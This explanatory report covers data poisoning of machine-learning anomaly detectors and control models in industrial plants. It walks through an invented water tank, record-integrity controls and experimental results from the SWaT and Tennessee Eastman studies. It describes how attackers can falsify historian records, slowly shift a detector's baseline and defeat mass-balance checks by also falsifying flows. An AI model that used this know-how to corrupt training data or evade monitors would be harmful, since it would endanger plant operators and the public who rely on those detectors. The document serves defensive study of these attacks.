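| Training file | Replacing the file | Write access to the developer's storage |

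A false value from the sensor or in the PLC also reaches the control loop, so the pump may behave oddly and operators may notice. Editing the historian or the labels doesn't affect the water, so the people best placed to poison the detector quietly may be those who handle records, including contractors who never touch the control equipment. CISA tells owners to find out where their training data is stored and who can view or modify it. It also warns that collecting the data in one place creates another risk, because attackers can use it to plan more targeted damage.

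### Outsiders with access to controllers

Attackers outside the plant have already reached some PLCs. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an August advisory issued jointly with CISA, the FBI and two other federal agencies, describes attackers who search the internet for poorly protected Siemens PLCs. They use AI to write scripts that pass for ordinary monitoring tools and can read and write a PLC's memory, configuration and control program. The agencies report read and write operations on data blocks, the areas of memory where a PLC's program can keep values such as a tank level. Water, energy, chemicals and food are among the most targeted sectors, according to Help Net Security's *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers* (2026).

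The advisory is good evidence that outsiders can write to the equipment where training data originates, but it doesn't report that anyone has used this access to poison training data. The agencies think the attackers are probably gathering information and preparing for later disruption, and they don't identify a plant where the attackers altered the process.

Poisoning also might not be their first choice, because an intruder who can write to the tank's PLC can stop the pump and do harm at once. Poisoned records do harm only if someone later trains a model on them and relies on it. Poisoning makes more sense for an intruder who wants a future attack to go unnoticed, or for someone who can edit records but can't reach the controls.

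*Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Iran-linked campaign against PLCs and operators' displays has also targeted equipment from Siemens and Schneider Electric. A false value on a display enters the training data only if the historian takes its readings from the display software. After such an incident, the owner should trace where the historian gets its values and keep records from the affected period out of training until someone has compared them with another source.

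### Why plant records are hard to verify

Many industrial protocols, the rules by which devices exchange messages, do not check who sent a message or whether anyone changed it. An intruder on the control network can often impersonate a device or modify a message undetected, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*. Secure versions have existed for over two decades, but CISA says in guidance quoted by MeriTalk that various barriers have prevented wide adoption. CISA identified these barriers by interviewing plant owners and operators, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). A secure protocol would show that a reading came from the tank's PLC, but the reading could still be wrong if the sensor is dirty.

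Serious faults are also rare, so a developer has few confirmed examples to compare with a doubtful record. If the tank has overflowed once in ten years, nobody can tell from the data whether that overflow was typical. CISA considers operators' expertise necessary for building good datasets, partly because safety-related edge cases are hard to capture. An operator may remember that the flow readings were unreliable one week, even though nobody logged the problem.

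Maintenance logs are a weak source of labels because they record when a crew did the work, which may be long after the fault began. The tank's pump model is trained to recognize the 30 days before a failure. Suppose a pump fails on day 100, but the crew logs the failure on day 110. The developer then labels days 80 to 109 as the warning period, when it was really days 70 to 99. As a result, days 70 to 79 are wrongly labeled as healthy, and days 100 to 109 are labeled as warning days even though the pump had already failed. Replacing a pump as a precaution can also create a false label, because the log entry may look the same as one for a breakdown.

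Developers sometimes fill gaps in plant data with synthetic data, usually by running a simulator or varying real records. CISA lists dependence on such data as a risk. A simulator can produce a thousand tank overflows, but they all reflect the simulator designer's assumptions about how overflows happen. Variations of a real record repeat any error it contains.

The speed of a change doesn't reliably separate an attack from an accident. *AI Data Security* (May 2025), joint guidance from the NSA and other agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, suggests that slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. But it also gives a change of units, which is abrupt, as a cause of drift. If an update switches the tank's inflow from cubic metres per hour to litres per second, the recorded value falls from 6 to 1.67 overnight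 without any attacker. An attacker could also move the readings slowly, by a millimetre a day. The speed of a change may still help a team decide what to investigate first.

### Controls on the records

The May 2025 guidance sets out several controls. The organisation cryptographically signs a dataset when ingesting it, and anyone who later revises the data signs the revision. The database is append-only where feasible, so a correction becomes a new entry and the original stays in place. Before each training run, the team verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, the team aborts the training and audits the whole database for changes. The table shows what these and related controls can do for the tank's records.

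| Control | What it can reveal or prevent | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance ledger | Shows which device or person supplied or changed a record | A false reading from a correctly identified sensor |
| Cryptographic hash | Reveals changes made after someone computed the hash | Earlier changes |
| Digital signature | Reveals a revision without an authorised person's key | A false revision signed by an authorised person or with a stolen key |
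| Restricted write access | Blocks edits from accounts that don't need to make them | Misuse of an account that does |
| Append-only storage | Prevents anyone from silently overwriting a record | A value that was false when it arrived |
| One-way export | Blocks commands from the AI system to the plant | False readings on their way out |
| Two-person approval of label changes | Stops one person from relabelling a disturbance alone | Collusion, or two people relying on the same wrong log |

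A hash can show whether readings have changed since it was computed, but not whether they were accurate at that point. If a contractor edits the March level readings on 2 April, a hash of the developer's export on 5 April won't reveal the edit. If the historian had hashed each day's readings at the end of that day, the edited days would no longer match their hashes. The plant must keep those hashes where the historian's administrator can't change them. It also needs a procedure for readings that arrive late, because adding them to a finished day changes that day's hash even when nobody has tampered with the data.

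CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* recommends setting read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. The historian could then read the tank level without being able to change it. The guidance also requires emergency access, because security must not stop operators from dealing with a dangerous situation, and suggests short-lived accounts with strict auditing. The audit should include the plant's records from periods of emergency access, since an emergency account may be able to alter data that ordinary accounts can't.

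A data diode is a hardware device that can enforce one-way export of plant data. NSA recommends one-way gateways for historian connections where appropriate. With one-way transfer, the receiving system can't request a lost reading again, so a gap may remain in the training file until someone fills it by hand or by estimation. Corrections that a developer makes outside the plant can't flow back either, so the plant and the developer may end up with different versions of the same month's data.

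A signature on a label change identifies the person responsible, but it doesn't show that anyone else looked at the evidence. Requiring a second approver adds a check, similar to the process CISA recommends for changes to control equipment, which includes engineering, safety and operational reviews before formal authorisation. The approver should look at the readings as well as the log, because someone who saw the flat level at 11:20 would probably question a label marking the whole morning as normal.

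Much of the May 2025 guidance addresses data collected from the web, where an attacker can buy an expired domain and replace the files that a dataset links to. This attack matters for a language model that drafts maintenance orders, but less for a detector trained on data from the plant's own historian. The advice on signatures and storage applies more widely, but it doesn't include a way to check whether the tank really held 2.50 m of water at 10:00.

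### Checking the records against the tank

A physical check can supply some of that missing evidence. Water that enters the tank must either leave or raise the level, so the three signals have to satisfy a mass balance:

change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ floor area

Suppose a partly closed valve limits a tank's inflow to 2.5 m³ an hour while customers draw 2.0 m³ an hour. If the tank's floor area is 1.5 m², the level should rise by (2.5 − 2.0) ÷ 1.5, or about 0.33 m, in an hour. A record that shows a flat level for that hour is suspect.

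The check needs a tolerance because no instrument is exact. If each flow meter is accurate to 2% and the level sensor to 1 cm, the recorded rise could reasonably lie between 25 and 41 cm. A flat level record would contradict the flows in less than five minutes. But flow errors accumulate and could amount to 1.4 m of water over a day. The check therefore works best over minutes or hours.

The mass balance would reveal the PLC's wrong scale, because the recorded rise would be only 80% of the rise calculated from the flows. It would also reveal the ten-minute clock error, but not the sensor that reads 0.1 m too high, since a constant error doesn't affect the change in level. Synthetic records pass automatically if the simulator used the same equation, even if they are unrealistic in other ways.

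Running the check on both the historian and the finished training file helps to locate a fault. If the historian's records pass and the training file fails, the error probably arose during export or cleaning. The historian check should therefore use each instrument's original timestamps, before an export program has adjusted them.

A failed check shows that at least one reading is wrong or that the equation leaves something out. For example, a leak of 0.5 m³ an hour would produce the same flat level even though every reading was correct. A cleaning program that deleted the record would remove a rare example of a real fault, and a developer who labelled it normal would teach the detector to ignore leaks. Someone should inspect the tank before deciding what to do with the record.

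The check fails if someone falsifies the flow readings to match the false level. A person who edits the recorded level to stay at 2 m can also raise the recorded outflow from 2.0 to 2.5 m³ an hour. The equation then predicts no change, and the false records pass. The real level still rises from 2 to 3 m in three hours, and the PLC stops the pump. The historian would show the pump stopping at 2 m, which contradicts the PLC's program, unless the person changed the pump's record too.

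Evidence from outside the historian is harder to falsify, but it may not be precise enough. The false outflow adds 1.5 m³ over the three hours. Customers' water meters would not reveal this if the utility reads them once a month, because the plant supplies about 2,160 m³ a month. A handwritten depth measurement in the shift log would reveal it if someone took the measurement towards the end of the three hours.

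## How does data poisoning change what a model learns?

A false record that passes these checks goes into the training file, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to fit it along with the true records. Enough similar false records can shift those parameters. The tank's anomaly detector may then reconstruct a dangerous pattern as closely as a normal one, so the pattern gets a low score and no alarm sounds. The error remains until someone retrains the model on better data, even if every live reading is accurate.

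NIST's current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying records. Its term for altering the model's parameters directly, for example by replacing the finished model file, is model poisoning.

### What the attacker is trying to achieve

NIST's taxonomy classifies poisoning by its aim. Availability poisoning makes a model worse at nearly everything, so that people stop using it. In the invented water plant, the detector might raise so many false alarms that the operators mute it. Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few cases the attacker has chosen, such as a level reading that stays flat while the pump runs. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to respond wrongly to a trigger. A detector with a backdoor might catch every stuck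 sensor except one that sticks just after two quick pump starts. The attacker must be able to cause those pump starts later, so a backdoor usually requires control over the live data as well as the training data.

The attacker's aim affects how likely the owner is to notice the poisoning. A general loss of accuracy usually shows up in ordinary test scores, but a specific error chosen by the attacker may barely change them, because the test data probably contains few or no examples of the event the error concerns.

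Attackers also differ in whether they control the labels. Someone who edits the maintenance log can relabel a failing pump as healthy, which Vassilev and colleagues call label flipping. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can falsify only the pump's sensor readings, and the labels still come from the crew's honest log entries. An anomaly detector's training data has only one label, "normal", which plants often assign to a period by default.

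In the main industrial example, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) tried to make a detector miss one chosen attack but otherwise work normally. NIST's taxonomy lists their work under availability poisoning. However, an earlier version, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), reserves "availability" for attacks that cause numerous false alarms and describes its own target as the detector's integrity. That description fits better because, under NIST's own definitions, making a detector miss one chosen attack is closer to targeted poisoning.

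### Evasion, false data injection, accidents and drift

An evasion attack alters the inputs to a trained model and leaves the training data alone. A backdoor attack is a borderline case because the attacker also alters live inputs to produce the trigger. It still counts as poisoning because the trigger would do nothing if the attacker hadn't first corrupted the training data.

False data injection sends wrong readings to a controller or a model in real time. *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning enabled Predictive Analytics* (2019) applies it to a model that predicts the remaining life of aircraft engines, with false values on 3 of 21 sensors. The attack doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model's accuracy should recover when true readings return. The difference from data poisoning is less clear when the plant stores the false readings, because a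 model may later train on them. Suppose an intruder sends the PLC a constant level of 3 m to keep the pump off overnight, and the next training run includes that night. This is still false data injection, although it later contaminated a training set, because the intruder wanted to cut off the water and may not have known that the detector existed.

Intent also separates poisoning from accidental contamination. If a technician marks an hour of disturbed readings as normal to avoid writing a report, the record is deliberately false, but it isn't poisoning because the technician wasn't trying to change a model. In both cases, the detector learns the same error and the owner has to repair the data. The distinction can also be unclear in research. Ozbek and colleagues use the word "poisoning" for continuity with earlier work, but they insert recorded attacks into normal data or add random noise,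 and don't calculate which false records would do the most damage. They consider all their tests weaker than an attack optimised with full knowledge of the model.

Drift can be the hardest data problem to tell apart from poisoning, although NSA's data guidance treats the two as separate risks. A level reading that rises by a few millimetres a week looks the same whether the cause is dirt on the sensor or an intruder, so someone would have to clean the sensor and measure again to find out.

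*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves that if an attacker can freely alter even one stored signal from a linear system, some poisoned datasets will match, value for value, an honest dataset from a different plant. Any checking program that passes the honest dataset must then pass the poisoned one. For example, the level in a tank with a floor area of 1.5 m² rises 2 m an hour when the tank gains 3 m³ an hour. If an attacker multiplies all its stored levels by 0.8, the records show a rise of 1.6 m an hour, just as honest records from a tank with a floor area of 1.875 m² would.

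The mass balance would reveal this change, as it would the PLC's wrong scale, because it uses the tank's measured floor area. The proof applies to programs that have only the data. It also assumes an attacker who knows everything about the system, so careless falsification may still be noticed. Shinohara and colleagues add that detection may become possible with further assumptions, such as a long enough stretch of attack-free data.

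### Stored records and periodic retraining

An attacker can poison an industrial model's training data either by corrupting the dataset a developer assembles before training or by falsifying new readings that the plant periodically uses to retrain the model.

Ozbek and colleagues distinguish two effects that poisoning an assembled dataset can have on an anomaly detector. Attack records in the normal set can widen the range of behaviour the detector accepts, while altered normal records can blur the boundary between normal and abnormal. An earlier version of the detector may not screen these records, so a large false change can enter the dataset all at once.

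Operators retrain detectors because plants change. Kravchik and colleagues cite a comparison of two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed, in which drift made a detector trained on the older data useless. They assume that the plant retrains its detector only on readings that raised no alarm. This screens out sudden changes, but each version of the detector then determines which readings are used to train the next. If one version accepts a slightly false reading, the next version learns from it and may accept one that is further off.

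An attacker needs write permission to change stored records, but can influence retraining with only the ability to supply new readings. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) describes this ability as permission to append. Append-only storage therefore protects old records well but does little against falsified sensor readings.

Real poisoning cases outside industry have happened through retraining. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires control over the training process. The incidents they list involved Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three kept learning from new material after release, and outsiders could supply that material. These cases show that poisoning through retraining can work, but they give little evidence of how often anyone would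 try it against a plant, because a plant's sensors are harder for outsiders to reach than a public chatbot.

### The attacker's problem in one formula

The attacker needs to choose false records so that a detector trained on them, together with the genuine records, raises no alarm during a chosen event. It must also raise no alarm on normal data. Kravchik and Shabtai state the goal in a form that comes to this:

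A(V ∪ E, w) = 0, where w comes from training on T ∪ P

A is the number of alarms that a detector with parameters w raises. V is a set of normal readings, E is the chosen event, T is the genuine training data, and P is the false data, which is all the attacker controls. The symbol ∪ means that the two sets are combined.

Data poisoning changes a model indirectly, through its training records. Training reduces the error over all the records, so the genuine ones counteract the false ones. Thirty days of one-minute readings contain 43,200 values for each signal, and an hour of false readings accounts for only 60 of them.

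An attacker needs the poisoned detector to raise no alarm on normal data. Ruining the detector could make it accept almost anything, but would probably also cause false alarms that prompt someone to examine it. To hide a stuck level sensor, the attacker must get the tank's autoencoder to reproduce a flat level while the pump runs, and still reproduce the usual rising level at the same flows. The narrow middle of the network has to carry extra information to tell these apart. If it has no room for that information, the network reconstructs normal data less accurately.

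Kravchik and colleagues also require that the false records raise no alarm, because the plant would otherwise investigate them or leave them out of retraining. This limits how far the readings can move between training runs. The condition is stricter when the detector checks overlapping stretches of data. If each stretch is half an hour long, a single one-minute reading can appear in 30 of them and must look plausible in each.

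In both papers, the physical process also constrains the attacker, who controls a sensor, because the PLC receives the same false values as the detector. If the invented tank's level sensor reads 0.12 m too high, the PLC starts the pump at a true level of 1.88 m and stops it at 2.88 m, while the recorded level still moves between 2 and 3 m. The average level in the historian hardly changes, so the detector learns almost nothing new from it. An attacker who edits the historian directly avoids this constraint.

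Both papers assume that the attacker knows the detector's parameters and its retraining schedule. Kravchik and colleagues defend this by arguing that state-sponsored groups often attack industrial systems. The assumption is reasonable for a worst-case test, but many intruders would know less. Success under these conditions also doesn't show how likely an attack is.

### A baseline that moves

A simpler detector shows how small changes add up. Suppose the plant adds a large reserve tank that is normally half full. Its level sensor is used only for monitoring and doesn't control a pump. The detector compares each week's mean level with a baseline, which starts at 50%, and accepts any mean within 5 points of it, so a week averaging 70% would raise an alarm. After each accepted week, the detector resets the baseline to that week's mean to follow seasonal changes in demand.

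Suppose false readings put each week's mean 3 points above the current baseline. The table compares a full reset with a rule that averages the old baseline and the new mean.

| Accepted weeks | Baseline after full resets | Highest level accepted | Baseline after averaging | Highest level accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% | 50% | 55% |
| 1 | 53% | 58% | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| 3 | 59% | 64% | 54.5% | 59.5% |
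| 5 | 65% | 70% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 80% | 85% | 65% | 70% |

The detector accepts a level of 70% after five weeks with full resets, or ten with averaging. No week raises an alarm, because each week's mean is only 3 points from the latest baseline. Comparison with the original 50% would reveal the change, which is why keeping a fixed baseline is a defence.

Kloft and Laskov analysed detectors of this type, which measure the distance between a new observation and the average of earlier ones. One of their update rules covers both columns of the table:

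new baseline = old baseline + (weekly mean − old baseline) ÷ n

Each false week moves the baseline by 3 ÷ n points, where n is 1 for a full reset and 2 for averaging. A shift of 15 points therefore takes 5n weeks, so the attacker's effort grows only in proportion to n.

A detector that gives equal weight to every week it has ever accepted is much harder to move, because n increases each week. Kloft and Laskov credit Nelson and Joseph with showing that the effort needed to move it then grows exponentially. If the reserve tank's detector began with a year of accurate records, the same false readings would need about 148 years to shift its baseline by 15 points. But such a detector adapts poorly to real changes. If the true level rose by one point a month, the baseline would fall behind and alarms would begin after about six months.

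Kloft and Laskov also prove that an attacker's gain can have an upper limit if genuine data keeps arriving. Suppose an independent sensor supplies every second week's mean, and the true level stays at 50%. Under the averaging rule, each genuine week halves the false shift, and the baseline never reaches 53%. The theory fits a plant less well when there is only one level sensor. Kloft and Laskov studied network traffic, where an attacker adds data to everyone else's, whereas an attacker who controls the only level sensor can replace every genuine reading.

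The example also fails one condition of the formal problem, because once the baseline is at 65%, an accurate week at 50% would raise an alarm. A detector with a margin of 5 points can't accept both 50% and 70%, whatever its baseline, so the attacker has to keep falsifying the readings until the chosen event. An autoencoder can accept several distinct patterns, which makes it more useful to the plant but also makes it easier for an attacker to hide an exception.

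### Consequences for different models

A poisoned anomaly detector does harm by failing to warn the operator when the event the attacker chose occurs. If that event is a stuck sensor, the operator loses the 39 minutes that a warning would have given them to deal with it. The detector does no physical damage by itself, because the PLC and the safety switch work without it.

A poisoned failure predictor gives bad advice over weeks or months. If its training data labels worn pumps as healthy, the maintenance crew may lose its 30 days of warning, and a pump may fail before the crew has a replacement ready. The opposite error makes the crew replace good pumps, which wastes money but is easier to notice when someone inspects the old parts. A vendor's model can also spread an error in one customer's records to all the other customers, although data from many sites may dilute it.

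When a model sets the controls, the error can affect the process directly. Some methods compute a controller from stored data without building an explicit model of the plant. Shinohara and colleagues study one that combines stretches of past records to match the latest measurements, predicts what different commands would do, and picks the commands with the best predicted result. False records lead to false predictions, even if every live measurement is correct. *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (2021) considers attackers who alter such data during or after recording. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) shows that a controller computed from altered data can destabilise the physical system.

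This instability can arise in a simple controller that measures how far the level is from its target, uses past records to calculate a correction, and applies the correction in full. If the records show only a third of the pump's true effect, the controller corrects three times too strongly. A level 10 cm too low becomes 20 cm too high, then 40 cm too low if the controller can also drain the tank. The swings grow until the equipment reaches a limit or the safety system intervenes.

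## What have experiments on industrial data shown about poisoning?

Ozbek and colleagues point out that few researchers have tested poisoning on industrial anomaly detectors. Most of the results come from recordings of one small plant, the Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) testbed in Singapore. Each of its six stages has its own PLC, which reads flow, level and conductivity sensors and controls pumps, valves and chemical dosing.

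The SWaT dataset holds 51 sensor readings and equipment states for every second of eleven days, or almost a million records. The plant ran normally for seven days, and researchers staged 36 attacks over the other four, each aimed at a particular physical effect. In attack 16, for example, the reported level of a tank falls by 1 mm a second, so the PLC lets in too much water and the tank overflows.

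These recordings suit poisoning research because they come from real equipment and show when each attack took place. But seven days of normal operation are too few to include a change of season or the slow wear of a pump, so a detector trained on them is exposed to less variety than one in a working plant.

### Measuring a detector's errors

Researchers usually compare detectors by their F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of attack records that the detector flags:

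F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The false-negative rate is the share of attack records the detector misses, or 1 minus recall. Suppose a recording of the invented tank contains 100 minutes of attacks, and the detector flags 80 of them along with 20 normal minutes. Precision and recall are both 80%, so F1 is 0.80 and the false-negative rate is 0.20. If poisoned training data makes the detector miss 60 of the attack minutes and it still flags 20 normal minutes, F1 falls to 0.50 and the false-negative rate rises to 0.60.

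On the SWaT records that Ozbek and colleagues used, a detector with an F1 score of 0.22 is no more useful by this measure than a program that flags every record. Because 12% of the records come from attacks, flagging every record gives a precision of 12% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.22.

F1 also counts records, so hiding a single brief attack may hardly change it. In their poisoning tests, Kravchik and his co-authors therefore measured whether the chosen attack still raised an alarm after the detector had retrained on false data.

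### From failure to success, 2020 to 2021

In February 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai reported that an autoencoder-based detector had resisted poisoning in all ten SWaT attacks they considered relevant. Seven of the attacks falsify a tank level reading, and the other three falsify a flow or pressure difference reading. The detector examined the attacked sensor and one related signal, two records at a time. It raised an alarm if a value differed from its reconstruction by more than 0.2, which is a fifth of the sensor's normal range. On the invented tank, the same threshold would allow an error of 20 cm.

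Kravchik and Shabtai generated false readings with two methods. One moves the readings in steps from normal values towards the attack's values. The other uses the detector's parameters to calculate which change would help the attacker most. Neither method could hide any attack at its recorded size, so the researchers made the attacks smaller and tried again.

The detector then missed four of the reduced attacks, but it had already missed one of them without any poisoning. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 caught that one, and adding two related signals to the detector stopped the other three. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that detectors that learn the physics of a process are harder to poison than image classifiers or malware scanners.

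A year later, Kravchik and colleagues reached almost the opposite result with the same two methods. They imitated the seven tank-level attacks and varied how many consecutive records the detector examined together. The table shows how many of the seven they hid.

| Records examined together | Hidden by the stepwise method | Hidden by the parameter-based method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 |
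| 20 | 6 | 5 |
| 30 | 6 | 4 |

Successful attacks also took more work when the detector examined longer sequences of records. With the stepwise method, attack 36 required one batch of false readings when the detector examined 2 records together, and 32 batches when it examined 30.

The threshold seems to have mattered more than the sequence length. Kravchik and colleagues used 0.1 for three of the attacks and 0.2 for the other four, and ten of the eleven failures in the table occurred at 0.1. The effect is clearest for attack 16. At 0.2, hiding it took only one or two batches at any sequence length, while at 0.1 neither method could hide it from a detector that examined ten or more records together.

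In one test on artificial signals, an attacker needed 123 batches of false data, although the detector's original training data was equivalent to only ten. Kravchik and colleagues consider such high numbers a sign of some natural robustness, because an operator may notice a long campaign, and ordinary changes in the plant may undo it. The SWaT results suggest less robustness, since 33 of the 45 successful tests there needed ten batches or fewer.

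### Why the results changed

The most likely explanation is that the 2020 tests used values recorded during the real attacks, many of which were far outside anything in the training data. In attack 32, the false level reached 1.8 on a scale where normal readings run from 0 to 1, which would be a reading of 3.8 m on the invented tank. An autoencoder has to change a great deal before it can reproduce such a value.

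In 2021, the team wanted to know the true reading behind each false one. The recorded attacks don't contain the true readings, so the team altered stretches of normal data in the same way the attacks had. No change exceeded the width of the sensor's normal range, so the false readings were closer to values the detector was trained on.

The number of signals can't explain the difference, because for attacks 33 and 36 both studies gave the detector the same four signals, the same threshold of 0.2 and two records at a time. Kravchik and Shabtai could not hide even greatly reduced versions of these attacks in 2020, but one or two batches were enough in the 2021 study. This also weakens the earlier finding that extra signals prevent poisoning, at least for attacks that stay near the normal range.

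The studies also differed in smaller ways, such as how the data was scaled and how long the detector was trained. Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time, so the explanation remains an inference. The 2021 result is more worrying for a plant owner, because a careful intruder would probably choose plausible readings over extreme ones.

Both studies are limited, however, because the false readings existed only in a file. No PLC responded to them, so the detector's input never included any resulting change, such as a pump stopping or a flow changing.

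### A simulated plant that reacts

In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) ran their experiments on the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer simulation of a chemical plant long used as a benchmark by control engineers. It has 41 measurements and, in the version they used, twenty controllers that correct disturbances. They ruled out a physical testbed because they needed hundreds or thousands of trials, some of which could have caused overheating or dangerous pressure.

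The controllers made poisoning much harder. When a sensor gave false readings, the controllers adjusted valves, which changed other signals that the detector was monitoring. At first, the detector raised alarms at the poisoned data. The false readings could also trigger an emergency shutdown too early, which would have exposed the attacker. The attack required training extra models to predict how the plant would react, and the parameter-based method was too erratic to use.

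With those additions, the stepwise method succeeded in all four scenarios the team had designed, each of which ends in a shutdown.

| Scenario | Alarms without poisoning | Alarms after poisoning | Batches of false readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| False increase in a feed flow | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| False increase in the separator's outflow | 349 | 71 | 5 |
| False decrease in the separator's outflow | 73 | 0 | 4 |
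| Separator's outflow fixed at one value | 133 | 0 | 4 |

The 71 remaining alarms came immediately before the shutdown, too late to help an operator.

This is the strongest evidence so far that poisoning can work against a process that responds, but the attacker had exceptional resources. The team used 19,537 simulated cases to predict shutdowns in one scenario. An intruder can't rehearse thousands of times on a working plant without anyone noticing, so they would need an accurate simulator. Some plants have one for training operators or planning changes, which is a reason to restrict access to it.

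The team also tested the stepwise and parameter-based methods on two more sets of water data, one from a simulated distribution network and one from a scaled-down physical network. Poisoning succeeded in 14 of 16 tests, and both failures occurred when the detector examined 30 records together. As in the earlier SWaT tests, the data was recorded beforehand, so it could not change in response to the attack.

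### When the attacker knows less

The 2022 evaluation also used artificial signals to test attackers who don't know everything about the detector.

Poisoned data often worked even when the attacker had prepared it for the wrong training procedure. Kravchik and colleagues prepared false data for a detector trained with one optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, and then gave it to detectors trained with two others. Their table shows 16 successes against the original detector, of which 13 also worked with one alternative optimiser and 9 with the other. In the text they report lower rates, 40% and 28%, apparently because they count each of the 16 successes twice.

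False data prepared for a detector that examined short sequences usually worked on one that examined longer sequences, but the reverse usually failed. In these tests, however, the team added all the false data at once, without screening it first.

False data prepared against an autoencoder failed in all 70 settings when used on a convolutional network, a different kind of neural network that looks for short patterns in a signal. The data still lowered that network's anomaly score by about as much as it lowered the autoencoder's, but not by enough to hide the attack. A design the attacker doesn't know is therefore an obstacle, but the result doesn't show that a more persistent attacker would fail.

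### Attack records in the normal archive

In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues asked how much worse a detector becomes if records of attacks slip into the archive of normal data.

They contaminated the training data for 11 detectors in three ways:

- Random injection adds randomly chosen attack records and treats them as normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the average normal record.
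- Feature noise leaves the number of records unchanged and adds small random errors to some of them.

Contamination was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. For most of the detectors, 1% is about 2,770 records, or 46 minutes of data at one record a second, which a single unlabelled attack could supply.

The table lists the detectors by F1 score on clean data. The last column gives the largest loss across all 12 combinations of method and amount, averaged over three runs.

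| Detector | What makes a reading suspect | Clean F1 | Attack records missed when clean | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Poor reconstruction of 30 consecutive records | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | Fewer training records nearby than its neighbours have | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector (ABOD) | Unusual angles to ten nearby records | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
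| Autoencoder | Poor reconstruction of one record | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | Long distance to the fifth-nearest record | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position outside a boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Poor fit to the main patterns in the data | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histogram-based detector (HBOS) | Rare values of individual measurements | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
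| Cluster-based detector (CBLOF) | Long distance from the large clusters | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Few random splits needed to separate it | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance (MCD) | Long distance from a centre computed without outliers | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

Random injection did the most damage. At just 1%, the score of the LSTM autoencoder, a network with a memory for sequences, fell from 0.881 to about 0.440. LOF fell from 0.876 to about 0.398, KNN from 0.848 to 0.335, and ABOD from 0.874 to 0.305. The LSTM autoencoder barely worsened at higher amounts, while the ordinary autoencoder declined gradually, reaching 0.566 at 10%.

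In their worst cases, LOF, KNN and ABOD scored between 0.20 and 0.22, about the same as a detector that flags every record as an attack. Each missed more than 70% of attack records in at least one test.

Similarity-targeted injection was often milder in small amounts but severely harmed the same three detectors at 10%. Ozbek and colleagues chose the records by a simple rule that ignores how each detector works, and an attacker who studied the detector could probably choose more harmful ones. The results therefore don't show that random contamination is worse than a planned attack.

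Feature noise had little effect, but the noise was small, with a typical error of 15% of each measurement's standard deviation. For the invented tank, whose level spends equal time at every height between 2 and 3 m, this would be about 4 cm, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Ozbek and colleagues don't claim to have tested the effect of an intruder who moves every reading in the same direction for weeks, which could differ from that of random noise.

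### Why detectors that rely on neighbours fail first

LOF, KNN and ABOD score a new record by comparing it with a few nearby training records. Suppose the training data for the invented tank includes ten half-hour stretches in which the level sensor was stuck at 2.5 m while the pump ran. If the sensor sticks there again, a KNN detector finds at least five stretches that are almost the same. The distance to them is nearly zero, so no alarm sounds. The thousands of correct stretches in the file don't change this, because the detector uses only the nearest ones.

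The numbers in the SWaT experiment fit this explanation. The 2,770 records average about 77 for each of the 36 attacks. KNN used a random sample of 50,000 training records to save time. If that sample was representative, it held about 14 records from an average attack, more than the five the detector needs.

PCA uses the whole dataset to find the few combinations of measurements that account for most of the variation, and false records making up 1% of the data barely alter them. The isolation forest builds each of its 100 trees from 256 records, and at 1% contamination only two or three of those would come from attacks.

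With clean data, the more stable PCA and isolation forest missed 31% and 42% of attack records, compared with 20% for the LSTM autoencoder. Contamination barely affected HBOS, but HBOS examines each measurement separately. On the invented tank, it would never flag a sensor stuck at 2.5 m, because that is a common level.

Ozbek and colleagues favour PCA and the one-class SVM as a compromise, since both did reasonably well on clean data and trained quickly. The LSTM autoencoder catches more attacks if someone has carefully checked the records. PCA is the safer choice on this evidence if 1% of them may be wrong, because its worst score, about 0.77, is well above the LSTM autoencoder's 0.44.

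### How far the results carry

Some features of the 2026 design probably exaggerate the damage. For ten of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues divided the records at random, so one second of an attack could enter the contaminated training data while the next, nearly identical second went into the test. The test therefore shows how the detectors respond when the same attack recurs, and they might still detect a new kind of attack. The random division may also have raised the pre-poisoning scores of detectors that rely on neighbouring records, which would make the drop after poisoning look larger.

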